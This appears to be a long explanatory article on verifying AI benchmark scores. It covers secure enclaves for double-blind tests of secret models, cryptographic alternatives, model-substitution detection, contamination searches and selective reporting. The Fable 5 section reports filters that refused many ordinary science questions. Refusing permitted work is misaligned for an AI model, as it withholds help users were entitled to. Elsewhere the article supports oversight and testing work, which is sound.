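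The new format didn't stay difficult for long. In September 2026, six months after the best model had scored 0.5%, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%.

Astra's Witness results are mixed evidence of how far this progress extends. Over the first five levels of each game, it scored 27.6, slightly below Opus 5, although its ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness was twice Opus 5's. But Astra completed all 20 levels in 10 of 85 attempts, compared with 2 for Opus 5. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, and may test open-ended innovation in its next benchmarks.

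When ARC Prize introduces another format, the best evidence of how models handle novelty will come from those whose training ended before anyone outside the foundation knew what the tasks looked like. ARC Prize should test those models with a harness that preserves their reasoning, so that a low score doesn't merely reflect lost memory.

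## Running secret tests on secret models inside secure hardware

Under every safeguard described so far, testing a closed model means sending readable questions to its developer's servers. With a secure enclave, the developer could load its weights and an evaluator could load her questions without either seeing the other's secret. Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 with a small Gemini model.

### Encrypted memory and the chip's secret key

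If the chemistry evaluator rents a machine from a cloud company, the company could copy her questions from the machine's memory, or run a different program from the one she asked for and send her false results. Enclaves defend against both, because they prevent the machine's operator from reading their memory and let her check which software is running.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signatures, but not to forge them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

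A separate key protects the data. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer this protection. The main processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, which slows the model down a little.

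Trask and colleagues stress that this still requires trust in the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer. The two could defeat the protection by working together, and a manufacturer that mishandled its certification keys would undermine it for everyone.

### Checking what an enclave is running

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the evaluator's questions if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer, so before she uploads anything, she needs to know exactly which software the enclave is running. The chip provides this information in a signed statement called an attestation.

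The attestation contains a hash of the software, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. An enclave loads its software in layers, from the firmware that starts the machine to the testing program itself, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control. Engineers call this measurement. In a common scheme, the chip combines the hashes step by step:

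mₙ = hash(mₙ₋₁, layer n)

A change in any layer therefore changes the final value.

This hash alone doesn't show what the software does, so the evaluator has to match it to source code that she, or someone she trusts, has read. Turning the same source code into a working program often produces a slightly different file each time, for example because the file records when it was created. With a reproducible build, the same source code gives everyone an identical file, so the evaluator can build the software herself and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. She can also leave this to others, since one honest person who publishes a different hash can expose a substitution.

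Somebody still has to read the code, because a chip will sign a measurement of unsafe software too. If the enclave allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the attestation. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems that have no remote login, keyboard or screen and that tightly limit what programs can send out.

The evaluator also needs to know that the attestation is recent and comes from the machine she is connected to. She sends a random number with her request, and the enclave includes it in the signed attestation, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. She uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the enclave she checked can read her questions.

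The lowest layer is firmware that the chip's manufacturer doesn't publish, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The evaluator has to trust the manufacturer for this layer, as she already does for the signature. She can reject outdated versions, because the attestation shows which version the chip is running. A cloud company can't give her a special version, since every user of the hardware gets the same one.

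### A double-blind test, step by step

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then uploads their number.

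In an AI test, the two secrets are the weights and the questions. Trask and colleagues use PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the exchange in seven steps:

| Step | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. They agree to run a test | What the evaluator tells it about the test | Which model the developer offers |
| 2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it | That the enclave is running | The same |
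| 3. Both request an attestation | The signed hash of the software | The same |
| 4. They may exchange mock versions | Invented questions in the right format | A stand-in for the model |
| 5. They upload their code and secret files | Its own weights and code | Her own questions and code |
| 6. They review and approve each other's code | Her code, except for any hidden passages | The developer's code, except for any hidden passages |
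| 7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result | The result, if they agreed on this | The result, if they agreed on this |

The party that starts the enclave can also turn it off, but has no other special powers. The mock versions let each side write code that will work with the other's real files. For example, the chemistry evaluator could supply five made-up questions with the same layout as her real ones.

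#### Approving code with hidden parts

Both millionaires can read the whole program, but in an AI test some of the code may itself be secret. The developer's code for running the model could reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's marking code could reveal her method.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even a secret program being made up of public elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each party can hide parts of its code. Another program then checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates, but she knows it can't transmit her questions.

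#### Deciding what may leave the enclave

The developer has a similar worry about the results, because dishonest test code could copy the weights into the output. If only a score out of 200 leaves the enclave, this risk is negligible. There are 201 possible scores, so the output can carry at most

log₂(201) ≈ 7.7 bits

of information, whereas even a small language model takes up billions of bits.

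The evaluator may also want the model's full replies, to check for marking errors. These could carry much more hidden data than the score, so the developer would have to read her code more carefully before approving it. The developer shouldn't get the replies, because they often reveal what the questions were. Even the score gives the developer some information if they repeat the test many times, as in the Kaggle competitions.

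### Early trials

Researchers first tried enclaves for AI testing on public models and public data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform from Microsoft Research India for testing models on private benchmarks. Its users can trust the model's owner, the test's owner or a third party with the secret material, or protect it with an enclave or cryptography. Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 took only 1% longer per test item on an H100 in protected mode than on an unprotected one.

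These measurements couldn't show whether two organizations would agree to use such a system. OpenMined examined that question in a 2024 pilot with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio as a stand-in for a confidential test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

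A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both files, and both organizations then reviewed and approved it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though everyone was on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time, about 96% of the total, preparing and approving the computation. Participants said they would like a simple sign that everything was in order, like the lock icon that browsers show for secure websites.

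The pilot protected the model's weights but not its architecture, which the researcher could see in full. This would be a problem for a real secret model.

#### Attaching a score to a particular model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to prove which model earned a score. After a test, the enclave signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, then publishes it in a public log. The hashes don't reveal the weights or the questions, but people can use them later to check whether another copy of the model is identical to the one tested.

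The developer can also serve its customers from an enclave. Before answering any requests, the enclave hashes the model's weights and stops if they don't match those of the tested model. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score. This would let customers whose requests go to such an enclave check that they are getting the model that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, using the version with eight billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, so the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an unprotected GPU:

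| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 48 times as expensive, mostly because it had no GPU. The same compressed model cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the protection itself about doubled the cost. Measurements on protected GPUs show a far smaller overhead.

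The drop in the MMLU score is more relevant to fairness, because if a developer has to shrink its model to fit into an enclave, the score may understate the product's performance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop to the compression and to a smaller limit on how much text the model could process. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two perform equally well.

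### Cryptographic alternatives

Enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Two cryptographic methods avoid this, but at a much higher cost.

#### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator calculate the model's answers together, each on their own computers, while exchanging numbers that look random. A simple version splits every secret number into two parts.

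Suppose the developer has the number 30, the evaluator has 25, and they want to add the two, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. The developer splits 30 into 81 and 49, which add up to 130 and so count as 30. It keeps 81 and sends 49 to the evaluator. She splits 25 into 60 and 65, sends 60 to the developer and keeps 65. The developer then adds 81 and 60 to get 41, and the evaluator adds 49 and 65 to get 14. These add up to 55, the right answer, but neither side can see it yet. They can keep calculating with their separate parts and combine them only to get the final result.

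Multiplying two secret numbers requires extra messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Rajore and colleagues measured the cost with a system called EzPC, using two machines with one H100 each:

| Model | Time per item, unprotected | Time per item, enclave | Time per item, EzPC | Data exchanged for the whole test, EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 3,167 GB |
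| BERT-Base (text) | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

At these speeds, Llama 2's 5,153-item test would take less than five minutes without protection and more than 17 hours with EzPC. The two machines would exchange about 39 gigabytes per item.

These figures are from 2024, and the methods have been getting more efficient. But the figures are for text samples of only 100 tokens on a model that is small by current standards. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens, a model 100 times as large would need about 34 hours for each question that used 10,000 tokens. This rough estimate suggests that the method would have to become thousands of times faster to be practical for testing the leading models.

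The method also requires both parties to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models may not want to reveal. The most efficient versions assume that both parties follow the procedure faithfully, although less efficient versions avoid this assumption.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove that each reply came from a model with those weights, without revealing them.

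This would stop the developer from secretly swapping in a different model during a test, but it wouldn't keep the questions secret, because the developer still runs the model on its own machines and has to receive the questions in readable form.

The proofs are also slow to generate. Schnabl and colleagues describe a system of this kind as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclaves, although their prototype had no GPU. If it were 1,000 times slower, a reply that took one minute in the enclave would take almost 17 hours with a proof.

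### The 2026 Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a secret model on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists DeepMind's partners as OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organization MLCommons, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) describes the institute as a think tank that promotes outside auditing of leading AI developers and runs pilot projects, but does not aim to become a regular auditor itself.

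The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. It ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google had stronger models by then, although it calls this one "frontier class", so the pilot is better evidence that the procedure works than that it is ready for the leading models.

AVERI tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of how models respond to requests involving hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts for each language. The pilot used reserve prompts that no model had processed.

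An enclave is very useful for a test like this, because Google's misuse filters would probably have flagged many of the prompts on the ordinary API. In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the model's replies afterwards, and its staff evaluated the replies. MLCommons normally uses a group of language models to judge replies. An evaluator who does the same has to run those models on her own machines or inside the enclave. Otherwise, she may send her prompts to another company.

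According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's institute then tested the model on its own unreleased prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

In their technical paper on the pilot, Trask and colleagues don't report how safe Gemini's replies were or compare its behavior in the enclave with its behavior through the ordinary API. Future pilots could easily make this comparison by running some of AILuminate's public practice prompts both ways. If the replies differed noticeably, the evaluators would know that the enclave had changed something besides the secrecy of the test.

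#### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of the full procedure in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

- AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. Google would have had to replace its proprietary components with open-source ones, which was too much engineering work for the project. AVERI knew about this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds exactly. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires private signing keys.
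- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more together than separately because they made AVERI depend on Google at several points where the full procedure would have used independent checks. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company, but it also owned the model, supplied the code that AVERI couldn't inspect and ran the service that checked the enclave.

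The uninspected code could have leaked the prompts only if the surrounding software had left it a way to send data out. It exchanged data with the other software through a local connection within the machine, so running the model didn't require network access. But to be completely sure, AVERI would have needed to inspect everything that could transmit data, or to have the approved list of operations enforced on the uninspected code.

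Even with these gaps, the pilot protected better against accidents than a promise of zero data retention would, because the readable questions existed only in the enclave's encrypted memory unless someone had built in a way to send them out. It protected less well against deliberate cheating, because it still depended partly on Google's honesty.

Future evaluators could reduce this dependence by running the enclave on a cloud the developer doesn't own and having an independent organization verify the attestation. OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute ran on Microsoft's cloud. Using another company's cloud would require the developer to trust the hardware to protect its weights in that company's data center, even if the company is a competitor.

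Researchers have also published attacks on enclave hardware, so Schnabl and colleagues say it should be possible to revoke trust in vulnerable versions. They suggest running a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This would make scores harder to fake but the secrets less safe, because breaking any one of the systems could reveal them.

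### Testing larger models

A single H100 can't hold the largest models. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters would fill the memory of 25 such chips, and running it would take more. As their next milestone, Trask and colleagues plan to link many machines through encrypted connections.

Large models can already run on several protected chips in one machine. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a trial in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. With ordinary software, the protection slowed the model by 6.7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, provided the platform and sells such services. The trial didn't have to protect a secret model, because anyone can download GLM-5.1, but it shows that speed is no longer a serious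 obstacle at this size.

The slowdown was 33.4% when the researchers also used tools that record the model's internal calculations. Those tools make the main processor send the GPU many more separate instructions, each of which must cross the encrypted link. An evaluator who needs only the model's answers avoids this extra slowdown.

Linking several machines creates another risk for the developer. Encryption hides the content of messages between chips, but not necessarily their timing. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that timing patterns could reveal proprietary details of a model and called for more research.

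The choice of chips can matter too. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, didn't yet support this kind of protection. A developer that serves customers from chips without it may have to adapt its model to different hardware for the test, which takes extra work and could make the tested model slightly different from the version on sale.

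### What a double-blind score leaves open

If everything works as intended, a double-blind test doesn't expose the questions to the developer. The evaluator can use the same questions for the developer's next model without worrying that they were saved in logs from the first round. She can also test one company in March and another in September without giving the first a six-month advantage.

If developers agreed to run their closed models in enclaves, ARC Prize could also test those models on its fully private puzzles. It could then look for leaks by comparing the results with the models' semi-private scores, which it can currently do only for systems that run offline.

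But an enclave can't erase copies of the questions that developers already have. If ARC Prize put only its semi-private puzzles into an enclave, the score would be as open to contamination as before. The AILuminate reserve prompts were a better choice because no model had processed them. Even so, people at MLCommons' data providers wrote them and could have leaked them, despite strict nondisclosure agreements.

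Double-blind testing also doesn't prevent format training. Google could train a model on AILuminate's public practice prompts, or on millions of similar ones, before loading it into the enclave. This may not be bad for a safety test, because a model that learns from practice to refuse dangerous requests is safer, provided it also refuses them when they don't resemble the benchmark. The double-blind test alone can't show whether the model refuses those other requests.

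The evaluator also needs evidence that the developer has loaded the right model. In the pilot, Google sent the weights into the enclave during startup, separately from the software. A measurement of the software doesn't identify the weights unless the software also hashes them and includes the hash in a signed statement. Even then, the evaluator has to compare that hash with one from the servers that customers use. The product may also include misuse filters or hidden instructions that the developer didn't load into the enclave, and these can affect a safety score as much as the weights do.

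Secrecy also doesn't prevent a developer from testing 27 versions of a model and announcing only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues' public log could help if the evaluator agreed to score a model only when the enclave published every result. Readers could then count the attempts and judge how much of the best score might be luck.

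## What independent auditors can verify

Anyone who publishes a closed model's score makes at least four claims, often without stating them: the model tested is the one on sale, its training data didn't include the test, the developer didn't keep the questions, and the tester got the score in the way described. An outsider with an API account can check little of this, but an auditor who also gets the developer's logs and training data can check more. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work inside their offices, in one case with nearly the same access as an employee.

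| Claim | API access alone | Logs and training data | Staff-like access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one on sale | Whether the replies have changed since the test | Which weights, filters and settings handled each request | Whether customers' servers run the same files |
| The test was not in the training data | Signs of memorization, which can reveal a leak but not rule one out | Exact copies and some reworded ones | Whether the data are complete and where they came from |
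| The questions were not kept | The contract and the account settings | Copies in the logs supplied | Copies elsewhere, such as in backups or engineers' own files |
| The score was obtained as described | Whether a rerun gives a similar score | The settings, the cost and the number of attempts | Unreported runs, and why the company published one and not another |

Each kind of access adds to the ones on its left. Even an auditor with access like an employee's can examine only the files and interview only the people she knows to ask for.

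### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

An auditor who requests a model by name through an API can't prove from the reply which weights produced it. The developer may have compressed the model since the test, or tested a version it never released. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged them, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

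Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, using the same settings. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so she can't expect the two sets to match word for word. She asks instead whether both could have come from the same source. One simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two replies have the same character. She then calculates

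D = (average similarity within the API's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose replies within each set agree at 40% of positions, but replies from different sets agree at only 35%. D is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. To see whether chance could produce this value, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time.

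With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught altered models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues used it in summer 2024 on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave replies that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the service was dishonest, since compression or a software fault can also cause one.

The test needs a reference copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. An evaluator can still collect replies on the day she runs the benchmark and compare them with later replies. This shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it ever ran the model the developer described. She should use ordinary prompts so that she doesn't send her secret questions again.

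A provider that diverts only some requests is much harder to catch. If it sends a share f of them to another model, D is f² times its value when every request is diverted. Diverting one request in ten therefore cuts D to a hundredth, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests were weak at detecting compressed models and random substitution. A provider could also recognize the tester's prompts and answer only those with the stated model.

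Auditors can learn more from a model's output probabilities than from its text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that requests a single token of output and tracks the probabilities returned with it. The method could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many APIs don't return these probabilities, and this method, too, can only detect changes.

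An auditor with access to the servers could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights that customers use. Attestation from a secure enclave could provide the same evidence without a visit.

#### When Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5

Confirming that the weights matched wouldn't have shown what customers of Claude Fable 5 were getting at its launch in June 2026, because Anthropic's filters screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal for flagged prompts unless they had turned on fallback, an option that retried the prompt on Opus 4.8.

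*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Evaluators who used Claude Code as their harness could miss the switch unless they searched the logs.

The evaluation company Vals AI published its results both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
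|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

If the two GPQA scores come from the same set of replies, they show roughly how often Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up the 37.6-point difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. It also got 55.56% right by itself, so it can't have refused more than 44.44%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%. The fall to 94th place reflects the filters and is almost no evidence of how much science the model knows.

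The effect depended heavily on the subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its ten-test index, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answered the questions diverted to it about as well as it answered the rest, it contributed about four of Fable 5's 53 points, and Fable 5 would have come first without them.

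On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the scored tasks. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, so the two figures probably cover different sets of tasks. Publishing the number of diverted tasks next to each score would have prevented this confusion.

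The relevant GPQA score is 93.18% for a customer who turns on fallback and 55.56% for one who doesn't. Neither score measures the weights alone. Evaluators couldn't get that measurement from Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so either score may go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

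### Whether the test was in the training data

A tester with API access can look for signs of memorization in a model's answers, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test questions.

The usual search looks for long runs of identical text, such as the 13-token runs that the Nemotron researchers used. It reliably finds exact copies but can miss a question that somebody has reworded. Suppose the chemistry evaluator's test contains this question:

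> What volume of 0.5 M hydrochloric acid will neutralize 25 mL of 0.2 M sodium hydroxide?

The training data might contain this version:

> A student has 25 mL of 0.2-molar NaOH. How much 0.5-molar HCl does she need to neutralize it?

The answer to both questions is 10 mL, but the longest run of words they share is "25 mL of 0.2". If the auditor searched for runs that short, she would find every laboratory exercise that uses the same quantities. A translation might share only the numbers.

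Missing reworded copies of test questions can make a model look much stronger than it is. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on such copies. Its scores on several popular tests rose to about the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model, but the usual text search would not have flagged the training data.

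An auditor can search the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. With 1,000 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, the embeddings would take up 200 terabytes, which a large developer can afford to store.

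Deciding which matches count is harder. A question about 0.3 M sodium hydroxide has almost the same embedding as the evaluator's question but a different answer, and it may come from an ordinary textbook. If the search wrongly flags one passage in a billion for each question, it will produce 100 false matches per question, or 20,000 for a 200-question test. Shuo Yang and colleagues had a language model judge the closest matches, which saves labor but adds that model's mistakes. The auditor can also start with the much smaller datasets from the later stages of training, where prompts from API logs would most likely end up.

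An auditor can measure how much a search of the training data misses by planting reworded and translated test questions in a copy of the data, as the Nemotron researchers did with exact passages. If the search finds 14 of 28 planted paraphrases, finding no matches in the original data is only weak evidence that they contain no paraphrased test questions.

#### Whether the auditor has all the data

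A perfect search is of little use if the developer has left out a dataset, deliberately or by mistake. Dishu Yang and colleagues examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For each one, they asked whether the test could have reached the model through its training data, a search during the test, or the testing software. To allow for gaps in the evidence, they counted a route as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was.

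Under this rule, the researchers couldn't count any of the 27 routes as closed. For all nine set-ups, they didn't know whether the test had been public before the model's training data were collected. Some of the judgments were also difficult. Two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 90 of 117 before they discussed their differences.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can help reveal data missing from the list of what the model was trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it. An auditor could have each checkpoint predict the text of the test questions. If the predictions suddenly improve between two checkpoints, and the data listed for that period don't contain the questions, the list may be incomplete. If the model trained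 on only a few reworded questions, the improvement might be too small to notice.

#### Searching without revealing the test

An auditor exposes a secret test if she loads it onto the developer's computers to search the training data for it. She could instead give the developer only hashes of the questions. Software would hash every run of 13 tokens in the training data and look for matches. The developer can't work out a question from its hash, and a match would reveal only text that the developer already had.

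But this method can't find paraphrases, because reworded text has different hashes. A search by meaning needs the questions in readable form. It would have to run in a secure enclave, or on the auditor's own machines with a copy of the training data, which developers are unlikely to hand over.

### Whether the developer kept the questions

An evaluator with only an API account has to rely on the contract and her account settings, but an auditor with access to the logs can search them for the questions. The auditor can also test the deletion system by sending prompts that each contain a unique random string, then looking for the strings after the developer should have deleted them.

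Suppose that one request in 100 leaves a stray copy somewhere. If the auditor sends 300 marked requests and can search everywhere, her chance of finding at least one copy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the auditor finds no copies of her requests, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of requests leave one. This calculation assumes that copies occur independently, but a badly configured log might keep every request made on one afternoon and none from the rest of the year. She should therefore spread her requests over several weeks and all the services that evaluators use. She should also use ordinary accounts and not announce the test, so that the developer can't treat her requests differently.

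This method checks how the system usually works. It can't show what happened to a particular benchmark run in March. For that, the auditor would need the records of who had access to the data and where they copied it. Staff-like access helps most with copies that no official record mentions. If the auditor is allowed to question staff, for example, an engineer may remember taking a sample of logs to investigate a fault.

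### Whether the score was obtained as described

A score can be free of leaks and still mislead readers about how the tester got it. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example. ARC Prize tested the model on the same semi-private games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of the levels:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
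|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, a step called compaction. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, this means Astra doesn't have to work out the rules again.

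The memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than at the highest setting without the adapter. With the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it wrote more of its reasoning in notes, which the harness kept.

OpenAI's API can return the preserved reasoning as an encrypted block, which the harness sends back with the next request, or keep it on OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize can't read it in either case, so it can't see which rules Astra had inferred or whether the block contains anything besides the model's own reasoning. Keeping the material on OpenAI's servers also creates a record of the test, which zero data retention is supposed to prevent.

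#### Which score is fair

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all developers alike. Every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to succeed under these conditions.

OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. It said that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. A harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move can disadvantage one developer more than another. The Decoder reports that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of interface, without features that Claude's already had. François Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this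 acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

The adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can achieve, because it relies on documented features that any developer can use. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, though those conditions can still suit one model better than another. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

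News coverage sometimes omits the labels. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that the comparable scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

#### Checking the other numbers in an announcement

Journalists found further problems in OpenAI's launch post just by comparing archived copies. According to TNW, Fortune's Emily Forlini found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, went from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell.

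OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the software and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said results often shift in the hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any figure they revise.

An outsider can rerun a public test and see whether she gets a similar score, but this won't tell her how many times the developer ran the test before publishing its score. A complete log would show the number of runs and the settings for each. An auditor inside the company could also check the log for missing runs, for example by comparing it with records of computer use.

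### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their analysis.

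Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It gives information about training as an example. An audit for leaked tests would depend on this kind of information.

METR's first large report shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic working on the report, beginning before the October announcement. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

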